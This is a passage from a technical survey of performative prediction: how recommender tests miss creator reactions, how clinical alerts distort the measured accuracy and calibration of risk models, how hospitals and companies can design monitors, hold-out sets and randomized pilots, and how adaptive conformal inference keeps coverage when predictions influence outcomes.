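Platforms usually test a new recommender system or page design on a small share of users and compare them with everyone else. Zheng and Zhao (2025) argue in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that such tests can miss how creators will respond. Suppose a test includes 2% of users, and a new thumbnail style would get 50% more clicks from them. A creator who adopts it would gain only about 1% in total clicks during the test, which is hardly worth the work, but 50% after a full launch.

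Zheng and Zhao, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, describe a thumbnail redesign that launched in two phases. Both times, tests before the launch found no significant effect on the main metrics, but analyses afterwards found an improvement. They suggest that creators had updated their thumbnails to suit the new format. Another explanation they offer is that content the design favored received more exposure and then more engagement.

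This is only suggestive evidence about creators, because Zheng and Zhao give no effect sizes and did not measure how many creators changed their thumbnails. Something else could also have caused an improvement after launch. If their explanation is right, testing more users at the same 2% share would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong effect.

*Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026), a study of how creators moderate comments, cites evidence that some creators believe algorithms favor provocative content and adjust what they make accordingly. These adjustments can change the data even if the creators are wrong about the algorithm. *ALM-MTA* (2026) describes a stable pattern in which users become more likely to upload content after watching something inspiring, so the platform may also gain new creators.

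Platforms may want some of these responses. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that allocates viewers' attention partly to encourage better work. The platform may show a video to people who don't value its quality enough for it to be worth their time, because the audience gives the creator a reason to make something that other viewers will value more. Quality estimates based on data from before such a policy would be too low for videos made under it.

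### Correcting for what the system chose to show

A platform can correct for selection if it records how likely it was to show each item to each user. Suppose 1,000 fans of a genre would click on a video 15% of the time, and 1,000 other users 5% of the time, for an average of 10%. The platform shows the video to 80% of the fans and 10% of the others. It records 120 clicks from 800 fans and 5 clicks from 100 others, so the raw click rate is 125/900, or 13.9%.

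The standard correction divides each observation by the probability of showing the video to that user. The fans' 120 clicks then count as 120/0.8 = 150, and the others' 5 clicks as 5/0.1 = 50. The corrected rate is 200/2,000, which is the true 10%.

Krauth and colleagues apply this idea to systems that retrain repeatedly. In each round, their method takes the probability of each recommendation from the current model, weights the responses accordingly and refits the model. The basic version fails when a probability is zero, such as when the platform never recommends the same film twice to one person. Their extended version fills these gaps with the user's response to the same item from another round.

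In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier method tested. In the other simulations, a system trained on randomly chosen items usually did even better, but collecting data that way would annoy users on a real platform.

The extended method requires three things:

- The system must have had some chance of showing each item to each user in at least one round.
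- Recommending an item to one user must not affect other users' responses, or responses to other items, in the same round.
- Users must respond to a given recommendation in the same way in every round.

The last requirement fails when users react to the system. Suppose users learn that clicking fills their feeds with similar videos, and fans then click 10.5% of the time and others 3.5%. The correction gives an average of 7% when applied to new data alone, which is right for as long as the platform keeps its current policy. If the platform limited similar videos, users would click 10% of the time again, so a platform using the 7% to evaluate that limit would underestimate the video. The correction gives 8.5% when applied to equal amounts of old and new data, which is wrong under both policies.

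The experiment by Cen and colleagues is a useful test with real people. They chose songs at random, so every song had the same probability of being played whatever participants had heard about the system. The correction would therefore weight all observations equally and change nothing. Yet participants used the like and dislike buttons nearly twice as often under one explanation of the system as under the other, and even perfect records of what the system played could not have corrected for that difference.

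Krauth and colleagues note that their method can allow for tastes that vary over time. This could help if viewers are gradually tiring of a genre, provided the model describes the trend well. But a trend fitted under one recommendation policy may not hold under another. To predict how tastes would change under a new policy, the model would need to include how often each user has seen videos in that genre, and the data would need enough variation in exposure to estimate its effect. Creators also change what they make, so a corrected click rate for last month's videos is weak evidence of how often users will click on this month's.

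To learn how users react to a policy, a platform has to vary the policy itself. It could randomly assign some users to a feed that limits similar videos and keep them there long enough to notice the change. Distinguishing a 7% click rate from a 10% one would take only about 1,350 independent showings in each group, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waiting for users to learn how the feed behaves is likely to be a greater burden than collecting the data.

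A small random group of users is not enough to test how creators will respond to a new system. Zheng and Zhao recommend raising the share of users on the new system in stages, including a stage with half of them, and checking whether the measured effect grows. They also recommend training each version only on data from its own users, though they warn that this can be too expensive on a large platform. Even at 50%, creators still get half their audience through the old system, so the test may understate how much they will change after a full launch.

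## Hospital risk models whose alerts change the outcome

Hospitals install risk models to change what happens to patients. A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, alerts doctors so that they will treat the patient before the sepsis develops. This intended performative shift makes the stated risks hard to check, because doctors try to prevent the outcomes that would show whether the model was right.

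### A correct warning that looks wrong

Suppose a model estimates a 40% risk of some event for each of 100 patients. Without the alert, doctors would not treat them, and about 40 would have the event. Chance would rarely bring the number below 30. Because of the alert, doctors treat all 100, which halves the risk, and only 20 have the event. An auditor who compares stated risks with observed frequencies will conclude that the model overstates risk twofold.

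If the hospital retrains on these records, the new model estimates the risk for such patients at 20%. Suppose the system sends alerts only at 30% or above. The next 100 patients get no alert and no treatment, and 40 of them have the event. Retraining on their records restores the 40% estimate and the alerts, so the forecasts alternate between 40% and 20%. In each round without alerts, 20 of the 100 patients have an event that treatment would have prevented.

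*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts this self-negating pattern with models that predict death. A poor prognosis may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. Suppose a model gives 100 patients an 80% risk of death when only 50 would die with full treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100 and they all die, the model appears to have underestimated the risk. Retraining raises the estimate to nearly 100%, and the hospital collects no more records of such patients receiving full treatment, so it can't discover that half of them would have survived.

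### Harmful models that stay accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) shows that a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves. In a hypothetical example, a medical center wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, and reserves radiotherapy for those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center now treats the wrong patients.

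As an invented example, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumors and half have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 30% to 50% for patients with fast-growing tumors, but survival is 70% with or without it for those with slow-growing tumors. The center used to treat everybody and now treats only patients with slow-growing tumors, so 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumors die within six months.

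The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died (a tie counts as half). It rises from 0.60 to 0.70 here because the policy has widened the difference in survival between the two groups. An alert that saves high-risk patients narrows such a difference and lowers the AUC.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same.

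| Whom the hospital now treats | Earlier practice | If AUC rises, the model was | If AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Treated nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| High-risk patients | Treated everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treated nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treated everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |

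In the numerical experiments, some harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when treatment did not work very differently in the two groups.

A calibration check would at first catch the harm in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 30% survived. But if the center retrains the model, it will predict 30%, which is correct as long as the center keeps withholding treatment. The model is then at a performative equilibrium and is well calibrated, but its use still harms patients.

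Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after release only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. So if a model's original risk estimates still match outcomes a year after release, its alerts may not be affecting outcomes. The proof covers the same simple setting, but with more features, benefits and harms could cancel out among patients who share a score, and unrelated changes over time could hide the effect of treatment.

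### Retraining in simulated intensive care

Akhil Vaid and colleagues used records of 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston to study the effects of retraining models. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The team simulated how doctors acting on the predictions would affect later models.

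| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a mortality model and retrains it once | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses a kidney model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses both models at once | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

After successful treatment, the records contain many survivors who had looked very ill. A model trained on those records is worse at telling who will die, so it has to flag more patients to catch the same share of deaths. This lowers its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. Among 900 survivors, each percentage point of lost specificity means nine more false alarms.

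The second scenario shows that one model's alerts can cause the problem for a new model. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that preventing a complication also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed it, so the records used to build the mortality model already reflect the earlier model's alerts.

The study used real patients but simulated the responses to the predictions, so the losses in a working hospital could be much larger or smaller. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals track which patients' care the predictions influenced. That would help, but it is hard when a score is one of many things a doctor considers.

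### Which risk the number refers to

In the opening example, nobody would have received treatment without the alert. In practice, doctors already treat some patients on their own judgment. Suppose they would have treated 40 of 100 similar patients anyway, chosen no differently from the rest, and that treatment lowers the risk of the event from 50% to 25%. With the alert, they treat all 100. Four different numbers could then describe the same patients:

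| Quantity | Value | Outcomes needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 50% | Patients randomly assigned to no treatment |
| Risk without the alert | 40% | Patients whose alerts the hospital withheld at random |
| Risk under current care | 25% | All patients since the release |
| Benefit from treatment | 25 points | The difference between randomly treated and untreated patients |

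A manager planning bed capacity needs the risk under current care, and an ordinary calibration check on recent patients is enough to validate it. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know the benefit of treatment. High risk is a poor guide to that benefit, since some high-risk patients can't be helped. The alert itself lowers the risk by only 15 points, because doctors would have treated some patients without it.

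*Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that hospitals should treat calibration error over time as a primary measure of clinical risk and report the length and severity of each period of miscalibration. This measure is useful only if the hospital first decides what the model should predict. If the model predicts risk without the alert, but the hospital compares its predictions with outcomes under current care, which includes the alert, a life-saving alert will make the model's measured calibration error large and lasting.

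A model could also predict the outcome that will follow once its prediction is announced. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tests this approach, called prediction conditioning, on a breast cancer dataset, using a simple simulation of how predictions affect outcomes. The approach could greatly improve accuracy, but the results depended heavily on the decision rule. The paper also raises the ethical concern that such models would, by design, steer outcomes towards whatever their users had specified as desirable.

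### Choosing what to monitor

Many hospitals may have no plan to check any of these quantities. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after release.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) shows how a hospital could design a monitoring plan by working out how the model affects its own data. Its example is a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician either schedules a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge or sends the patient home without one. The model estimates each patient's risk both with and without follow-up.

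The apparent error in the opening example disappears if the model predicts risk both with and without treatment. It would have predicted a 40% risk without treatment and 20% with it. Doctors treated all 100 patients and 20 had the event, which matches the prediction for treated patients. The auditor mistakenly compared treated patients with the prediction for untreated ones. The difference between the two predictions is also the benefit of treatment. In the radiotherapy example, it would have shown that going without radiotherapy would harm patients with fast-growing tumors the most.

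Feng and colleagues consider three criteria a monitor could check. The first two use the positive predictive value (the share of patients predicted to be readmitted who are readmitted) and the negative predictive value (the share of patients predicted not to be readmitted who are not).

1. **Average performance.** Both values must stay above set thresholds across all patients. This is easy to interpret, since the hospital approved the model on the same figures, but a decline in one group can go unnoticed if another group improves.
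2. **Subgroup performance.** Both values must stay above thresholds in each of several predefined groups. The hospital needs more data before release to set these thresholds, and has to allow for the false alarms that come from running many tests.
3. **No overconfidence.** For every kind of patient, the predicted risk must not be more extreme than the true risk by more than a tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, a prediction of 80% requires a true risk of at least 78%, and a prediction of 10% requires one of at most 12%.

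The third criterion is the strictest and the closest to calibration, although it does not penalize predictions that are too moderate. An alarm can be hard to interpret because a very small group may have triggered it, or the model may never have been well calibrated.

### The assumptions and data each criterion needs

The first two criteria concern how the model would perform if every patient received the same option. Suppose nine in ten high-risk patients get a follow-up appointment. The one who doesn't represents all ten, so the monitor counts that patient ten times, as in the correction Krauth and colleagues applied to recommendations.

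Reweighting requires positivity, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving follow-up and some chance of going without it. If doctors follow every alert, all high-risk patients receive follow-up, so there are none without it to reweight. A more accurate model makes this problem more likely, because doctors have more reason to follow its alerts.

It also requires conditional exchangeability, meaning that among patients with the same recorded information, those who get follow-up would have had the same outcomes as the others, whether both groups got it or neither did. This fails if doctors schedule follow-up for people who seem frail in ways the records don't capture. Randomly assigning follow-up guarantees exchangeability.

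The third criterion compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the option she received. If doctors start scheduling more appointments, the monitor gets more tests of the prediction with an appointment and fewer of the prediction without one. A correct prediction stays correct, so no reweighting is necessary.

| Criterion | Data | Assumptions | Period for learning doctors' habits |
|---|---|---|---|
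| Average or subgroup performance | Randomized | Positivity | No |
| Average or subgroup performance | Doctors' own choices | Positivity and conditional exchangeability | Yes |
| No overconfidence | Randomized | None | No |
| No overconfidence | Doctors' own choices | Conditional exchangeability | No |

The learning period is the time after release when doctors use the model but the hospital does not yet monitor it. The hospital needs this time to estimate how often doctors choose each option, and must then watch for changes in those rates.

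*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that a monitor of this third type can ignore the effect of treatment decisions even without conditional exchangeability, as long as the bias in who gets treated stays constant over time. A constant bias seems doubtful just after a release, when doctors are still deciding how far to trust the model.

### How quickly the monitors notice a change

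All the monitors use a CUSUM chart, which adds up evidence of poor performance and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. If the threshold for the positive predictive value is 70%, for example, each correct prediction of readmission subtracts 0.3 from the total and each wrong one adds 0.7. These cancel out on average when the true value is 70%, but if it falls to 60%, the total grows by about 0.1 per flagged patient. Since nobody knows when a decline might begin, the chart uses whichever starting point gives the largest total.

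Feng and colleagues compared the monitors on simulated patients. After the first 500 patients, they changed the true risks under only one of the two options by 10 or 20 percentage points, either for everybody or for a group making up 35% to 40% of patients. They set the limits so that each monitor had a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. The simulated doctors followed the model closely. If it predicted that follow-up would cut a patient's risk by 50 percentage points, she had a 95% chance of getting it, compared with 73% in the randomized version.

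When risks changed for everybody, a naive monitor that ignored treatment decisions detected the change fastest, partly because the observed positive predictive value had already dropped when doctors started using the model. In some other cases it was among the slowest.

Among the monitors that accounted for treatment, those checking for overconfidence were consistently the most powerful, especially when the change was small or confined to a few patients. Monitoring subgroups sometimes worked better than monitoring the average and sometimes worse, depending on how widespread the change was and whether the hospital had picked the right groups.

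Randomizing did not always help. Doctors choosing for themselves sent more patients home without follow-up than the randomized version did, so changes in the risk without follow-up showed up sooner in data from their choices. The randomized data was faster only for changes in the risk with follow-up. The overconfidence monitors performed about equally well on both kinds of data.

Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for overconfidence using doctors' own choices is a reasonable strategy for this hospital, though the model may need recalibrating first. The simulation favored this criterion in one respect, because it lowered actual risks above 50% and raised those below it. That made the model's predictions too extreme, which is what the criterion checks for. The simulation favored the alternatives in other respects, for example by assuming that the hospital had learned doctors' habits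 perfectly.

A more serious limitation is that the simulated doctors based their decisions only on the model's predictions. This guaranteed conditional exchangeability, so the simulation can't show how the recommended monitor performs when doctors act on information that isn't in the records. Real hospitals may also have other biases. For example, a hospital may be more likely to readmit emergency patients because the model previously rated them as high-risk.

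None of these monitors measures whether patients are better off. To measure that, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

### Getting more from a randomized trial

Randomized data are expensive to collect, so the number of patients a hospital needs matters. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) used data from a real trial of 1,518 patients discharged from Michigan Medicine. The hospital randomly assigned patients to receive check-in phone calls or not, and recorded who had an unplanned readmission within 30 days. It wanted to know whether a newer risk model from the software company Epic predicted readmission better than the index it was already using.

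The standard method uses only patients who received no call, because the calls may have prevented some readmissions. Chen and colleagues also use the 58% who received calls, by estimating what would have happened to them without one. If a patient received a call and was not readmitted, and the call lowered her risk by an estimated 10 percentage points, their method counts her as 0.1 of a readmission and 0.9 of a non-readmission. It averages this result with one based on a separate estimate of each patient's risk without a call.

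The standard method needed over 1,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the Epic model's modest advantage, while the new method needed only about 200. Averaging the results from the two groups needed about 500, but that method is biased and ranked models less accurately in a test on antibiotic resistance data.

The comparison used AUC, so it shows which model ranks patients better, not whether either is calibrated. The new method also depends on good estimates of the calls' effect, which are hard to get from 200 patients. Chen and colleagues advise checking the quality of those estimates first.

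### Withholding alerts from some patients

To learn the risk without the alert, a hospital can withhold scores for a random group of patients, called a hold-out set, and retrain only on their outcomes. Suppose it has 2,000 patients a year like those in the opening example and withholds alerts for 100 of them. About 20 of those 100 will have an event that treatment would have prevented, and the hospital will learn the risk to within about 10 percentage points. If it instead retrained on the other patients' records, the model would stop sending alerts for such patients, and about 400 more would have the event the following year.

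That comparison favors withholding, but the hospital could also keep the old model. Doing so has no disadvantage at first, although the model becomes less accurate as patients and treatments change. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) lists the same three options and argues that each violates some ethical principle, so hospitals have to weigh the risks case by case.

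Chislett and colleagues compare two real models. SPARRA estimates the risk of emergency admission over the next year for patients in Scotland, and family doctors can look up the scores. A doctor without the score can still assess the patient, and any harm is likely to be small and delayed, so a hold-out set may be acceptable. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its prediction every 15 minutes for people already in hospital, and a missed warning could be fatal. They consider a hold-out set there a "gross violation" of research ethics, even with consent, because the patients are too ill to give it freely.

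This argument depends on the alerts helping patients, which Chislett and colleagues assume of accurate models in general. The radiotherapy example shows that an accurate model can be harmful, so a hospital can't conclude from good predictions alone that patients would be worse off without an alert. The case for a comparison group is therefore strongest at the first release, when nobody knows whether the alerts help. Hospitals can often introduce a model in stages, and choosing the order at random creates a comparison group without withdrawing an alert that doctors already rely on. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales that introduced an emergency admission model this way.

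Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, and a model retrained on their data may be less accurate for everyone else. Withholding scores from whole hospitals or districts gives neighbors the same care but makes care depend on where people live. The review board for the Michigan trial classed the trial as quality improvement and waived consent because the hospital already ran the program being randomized.

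*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns against trying to avoid the problem with a natural hold-out set of patients who triggered an alert but received no treatment. Doctors may have left them untreated because the patients looked healthier than their scores suggested, in which case their outcomes would understate the risk for other patients.

A hospital can estimate an alert's effect without withholding any alerts by comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If the threshold is 30%, patients with scores of 29% and 31% are nearly alike, but only those at 31% trigger an alert. If 29% of the patients below the threshold and 16% of those above it have the event, the alert probably lowered the risk by about 13 percentage points. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this design to models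 that keep learning and tests it in simulations of a cardiovascular risk model. The comparison works only near the threshold, so it reveals little about patients with a risk of 80%, for whom withholding an alert would usually be hardest to justify.

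## How a monitor can detect the system's own effect and respond to it

When coverage drops after release, an operator can tell that the system's uncertainty estimates are wrong, but not why. Retraining may be enough if the economy has changed, but if people are reacting to the system, retraining will set off another reaction. To tell these causes apart, the operator has to find out how much of the change the system's own predictions caused.

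### Why ordinary logs cannot show the system's effect

Most operators log each case's features, the prediction and the outcome. Suppose the company from the demand example now forecasts demand in many towns, always at half a unit per thousand residents. A town of 10,000 people gets a forecast of 5 units, and demand there is 6. The ratio of demand to forecast is the same in other towns.

The forecasts may have no effect, in which case demand is 0.6 units per thousand residents. Or each thousand residents may create 0.35 units of demand and each unit of forecast another 0.5. With 10,000 residents and a forecast of 5, that also gives 3.5 + 2.5 = 6. Both explanations fit the logs perfectly, but if the company raises its forecast to 6, demand stays at 6 under the first explanation and rises to 6.5 under the second.

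Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this problem is general. If the prediction is a fixed function of the features, the logs contain only one prediction for each combination of features, so collecting more cases cannot show what effect a different prediction would have had. In their simulations, adding the old prediction as an input to the new model made the new model worse unless something else separated the prediction's effect from that of the features.

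The shape of the data can sometimes separate the forecast's effect on demand from the direct effect of the features. Suppose population directly affects demand only linearly, but the forecast also includes a squared term, 0.01 times the square of the population in thousands. If demand then contains a squared term half that size, each unit of forecast must add half a unit of demand. A cut-off can also separate the two effects, as in the comparison of patients just above and just below an alert threshold. Both methods depend on assumptions about how the features directly affect the outcome, which a monitor can't fully check from the logs.

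### Randomizing the prediction

Randomly varying the predictions removes the need for those assumptions. If the company publishes a forecast of 5.5 for a random subset of its towns of 10,000 people and 4.5 for the rest, any difference in demand beyond chance comes from the forecasts. The company has to log the forecast it published as well as the one its model produced.

Measuring a system's effect through small random changes to its predictions requires a lot of data. Suppose a system makes a separate prediction for each of 10,000 people, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Randomly raising or lowering each prediction by 0.1 measures how much outcomes shift per unit change in the prediction, with a standard error of 0.1. Changes of 0.5 would reduce the standard error to 0.02 but make the predictions worse. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention other objections, including harm to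 users and the loss of commercial value. A lender, for example, would have to assign interest rates at random, which they say regulation did not permit. Some systems already contain usable randomness, such as noise the developer adds to protect privacy.

For yes-or-no predictions, *Actions Have Consequences* proposes assigning the prediction by coin toss and comparing outcomes in the two groups with a chi-squared test. It estimates that each group needs about 3.84 × 2p(1 − p)/d² cases, where p is the average frequency of the outcome and d is the difference in frequency between the groups. If the outcome occurs 10% of the time after one prediction and 20% after the other, the formula gives 98 cases per group. For 10% and 11%, it gives about 7,200. These numbers are too low for planning, because the expected result only just reaches significance at these sample sizes, so a real effect would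 go undetected about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many cases.

The paper also applies the test to clicks by shoppers on the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of its page. Placement affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), but there was no sign of an effect in the women's data (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only about half of samples of 100,000 recommendations. Placement isn't a prediction in the usual sense, so the result is evidence that the test can find small reactions in real data, but not evidence about forecasts. The test compares only averages, so it can miss an effect when people react in opposite directions.

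### A pilot in two regions

A public forecast can vary between regions, though not between individuals. Suppose the company publishes a forecast of 2 in one region and 3 in another, and average demand is 3 in the first and 3.5 in the second. Raising the forecast by one unit added half a unit of demand, so L is 0.5. Without the forecast's influence, demand would have been 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. The equilibrium forecast is therefore 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, which the company hasn't tried in either region.

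With 100 outcomes per region, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.22 to 0.78 for L and about 3.4 to 5.9 for the equilibrium. With 10,000 per region, the interval for the equilibrium narrows to about 3.9 to 4.1. These intervals assume that demand changes linearly with the published number. The company could check that by publishing 4 in a third region, where average demand should also be 4 if the assumption holds.

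Collecting more outcomes doesn't help if the comparison is misleading. The table shows what the company would conclude in three situations where the right answers are still 0.5 and 4.

| Problem with the pilot | Demand after forecasts of 2 and 3 | Estimated L | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| The second region's demand was 0.2 higher anyway | 3 and 3.7 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
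| A fifth of the reaction is to the other region's forecast | 3.1 and 3.4 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| The company measures demand halfway through the reaction | 2.5 and 2.75 | 0.25 | 2.7 |

Using many regions and assigning the forecasts to them at random limits the error that differences between regions add to the estimate of L. If baseline demand varies between regions with a standard deviation of 0.2, these differences alone give the estimate a standard error of 0.28 with one region per forecast. The standard error falls to 0.09 with ten regions per forecast and to 0.04 with fifty.

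A company that plans to change its forecast in every region can do so in stages, choosing the order at random. Suppose hot weather raises demand by 0.3 in the month when one region's forecast goes from 2 to 3. Demand there rises from 3 to 3.8, so a before-and-after comparison gives an estimate of 0.8 for L. In a region whose forecast hasn't changed yet, demand rises from 3 to 3.3. Subtracting that 0.3 rise from 0.8 leaves 0.5, the effect of the forecast.

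The hot weather also moves the equilibrium from 4 to 4.6. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to data that change both in response to the model and for outside reasons, and analyses when repeated retraining can keep up. In the demand example, if baseline demand rises by 0.1 between retrainings, the forecast ends up 0.2 too low each time, compared with 0.1 without feedback.

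### Spillover and slow reactions

In the third row of the table, people hear the other region's forecast as well as their own. The two regions then behave more alike, so the company underestimates L. If it published its estimated equilibrium of 3.6 everywhere, demand would be about 3.8.

Spillover can also exaggerate the effect. If a navigation app warns drivers off one road and they all move to the road it is being compared with, the difference in traffic between the roads is twice the number of drivers who moved. Fybish and Susnjak review the use of a comparison group that gets no predictions, which has the same weakness when people in the group can see what others do. It helps to use distant regions and to vary the share of people who get the new prediction from region to region. Comparing the people who didn't get it across regions then shows how strong the spillover is. Mendler-Dünner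 and colleagues' identification results do not cover spillover, which they leave to future work.

Slow reactions are easier to notice in a longer pilot. Suppose half of the remaining reaction takes place each month. The pilot would estimate L at 0.25 after one month, 0.38 after two and 0.44 after three. An operator can plot the estimate against the time since release and wait for it to level off, but a longer pilot also leaves more time for outside events to interfere. If the outcome is a loan default a year later, the estimate may not level off within the model's useful life.

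### The checkerboard detector

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector, CB-PDD, for systems that process a continuous stream of cases. CB-PDD tests whether giving cases a certain label makes similar cases more or less common.

Suppose a marketplace labels new listings as "promising" or not, and sellers copy whatever gets the label. For the first 1,000 listings, the detector overrides the model and labels every cheap item promising and every expensive one not promising. It then swaps the labels after every 1,000 listings. If sellers react, cheap listings become more common in the first period and less common in the second, whereas a general trend towards cheap goods would continue through both. With more than two price bands, a chart of the labels over time looks like a checkerboard.

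Within each period, the detector compares the first 100 cases with the last 100. It records how much each class grew or shrank, separating changes where the imposed label was correct from those where it was wrong. At the end, after 100,000 cases in the standard simulation, a Mann–Whitney test checks whether one set of changes tends to be larger than the other.

Longer periods made reactions easier to detect because the reactions had more time to build up. When there was no reaction, the detector still reported a reaction in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the settings. Gower-Winter and colleagues find these rates promising, but the highest is well above the test's nominal significance level of 1%, so an operator shouldn't take a single detection as proof.

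The detector worked less well when it shared the stream with a real model that also influenced the cases. The simulated population adjusted to that model and then stopped changing, so the detector had no change to find. Any monitor that looks for change has this problem at a performative equilibrium, where the system may be influencing everybody while the data look stable. Such a monitor therefore has to start before or soon after the release.

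Outside drift can hide a reaction to the system or look like one. Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they came more often than the label swaps, in which case they obscured the signal. Slow drift did little harm in the simulations, but Gower-Winter and colleagues describe how it could mislead the detector. If a cluster of cases drifts from one band into the next within a single period, the detector may mistake this for a reaction, or the drift may cancel out a real one. A seasonal cycle that matched the timing of the swaps could also mislead the detector, so swapping the labels at random times would be safer.

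Two standard drift detectors, ADWIN and DDM, were also tested. ADWIN, which monitored the features, detected all but the weakest reactions caused by the deployed model and did better than CB-PDD, but it can't distinguish these reactions from outside drift. DDM, which raises an alarm when a model's errors increase, detected nothing in any scenario because the simulated feedback could make the model more accurate.

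All of these reactions were simulated. CB-PDD failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of cases belonged to the rarer class, which suggests it may work poorly for fraud detection. It also has to mislabel real cases on purpose, which might be acceptable in a marketplace but not in a hospital.

### Adjusting the sets as outcomes arrive

Finding the cause can take months, and the system keeps issuing prediction sets in the meantime. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep average coverage on target without knowing the cause. Their method replaces the fixed miss rate α in conformal prediction with a working value α_t, and updates it after every outcome:

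α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the last set missed the outcome and 0 if the set contained it, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working value by 0.0045 and widens the next set. A hit raises the working value by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

In the demand example, the old interval covers 74% of outcomes once the company has published a forecast of 2. Coverage returns to 90% once the working value falls from 0.1 to about 0.022, which widens the interval from 2 ± 1.645 to 2 ± 2.28. With this step size, that takes a few hundred outcomes.

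The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases. After T cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ),

where α₁ is the starting value. The proof is short. If the working value falls below zero, the next set includes every possible outcome and can't miss, so the value rises again. If it goes above one, the set is empty and must miss, so the value falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Every surplus miss pushes it down by the same amount, so there is a limit to how many surplus misses can accumulate.

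Starting from α₁ = 0.1, the bound is 0.905/(0.005T). For 1,000 labelled cases it is 0.181, which guarantees only that coverage was at least 71.9%. For 10,000 it is 0.0181, which puts coverage between 88.2% and 91.8%. A step size of 0.05 would tighten the bound for 1,000 cases to 0.019, but the prediction sets would be erratic. Three misses in a row would push the working value from 0.1 to below zero.

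Since the proof assumes nothing about where the cases come from, it holds even when people react to the prediction sets. Ordinary recalibration lacks this protection, as the self-driving vehicles showed. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on past stock prices, so nobody could react to its predictions. They examined 12 stocks and presented four for which fixed sets clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage over rolling two-year windows stayed within the range expected from chance alone.

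### What an average over time permits

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because coverage holds only on average over the stream of cases. A system that covers 900 outcomes and then misses 100 in a row still has 90% coverage, but the earlier 900 would be little help to a bank if the misses came during a financial crisis.

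The adaptive method limits such runs but doesn't prevent them. With a step size of 0.005 and a working value of 0.1, it can miss 23 times in a row before its sets include every possible outcome. A car that misjudges that many pedestrians in a row may hit one before the method corrects itself.

The sets can also be useless. Suppose the model has become so poor that every set that excludes any outcome misses the true one. The method then settles into a cycle of one miss followed by nine sets that include every outcome. Its coverage is exactly 90%, but every set is either wrong or uninformative. An operator should therefore track the size of the sets as well as their coverage, and look at recent cases and important groups separately.

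The updates also need outcomes, so a lender that learns about defaults a year later is correcting for last year's borrowers.

### Reweighting and how it can fail silently

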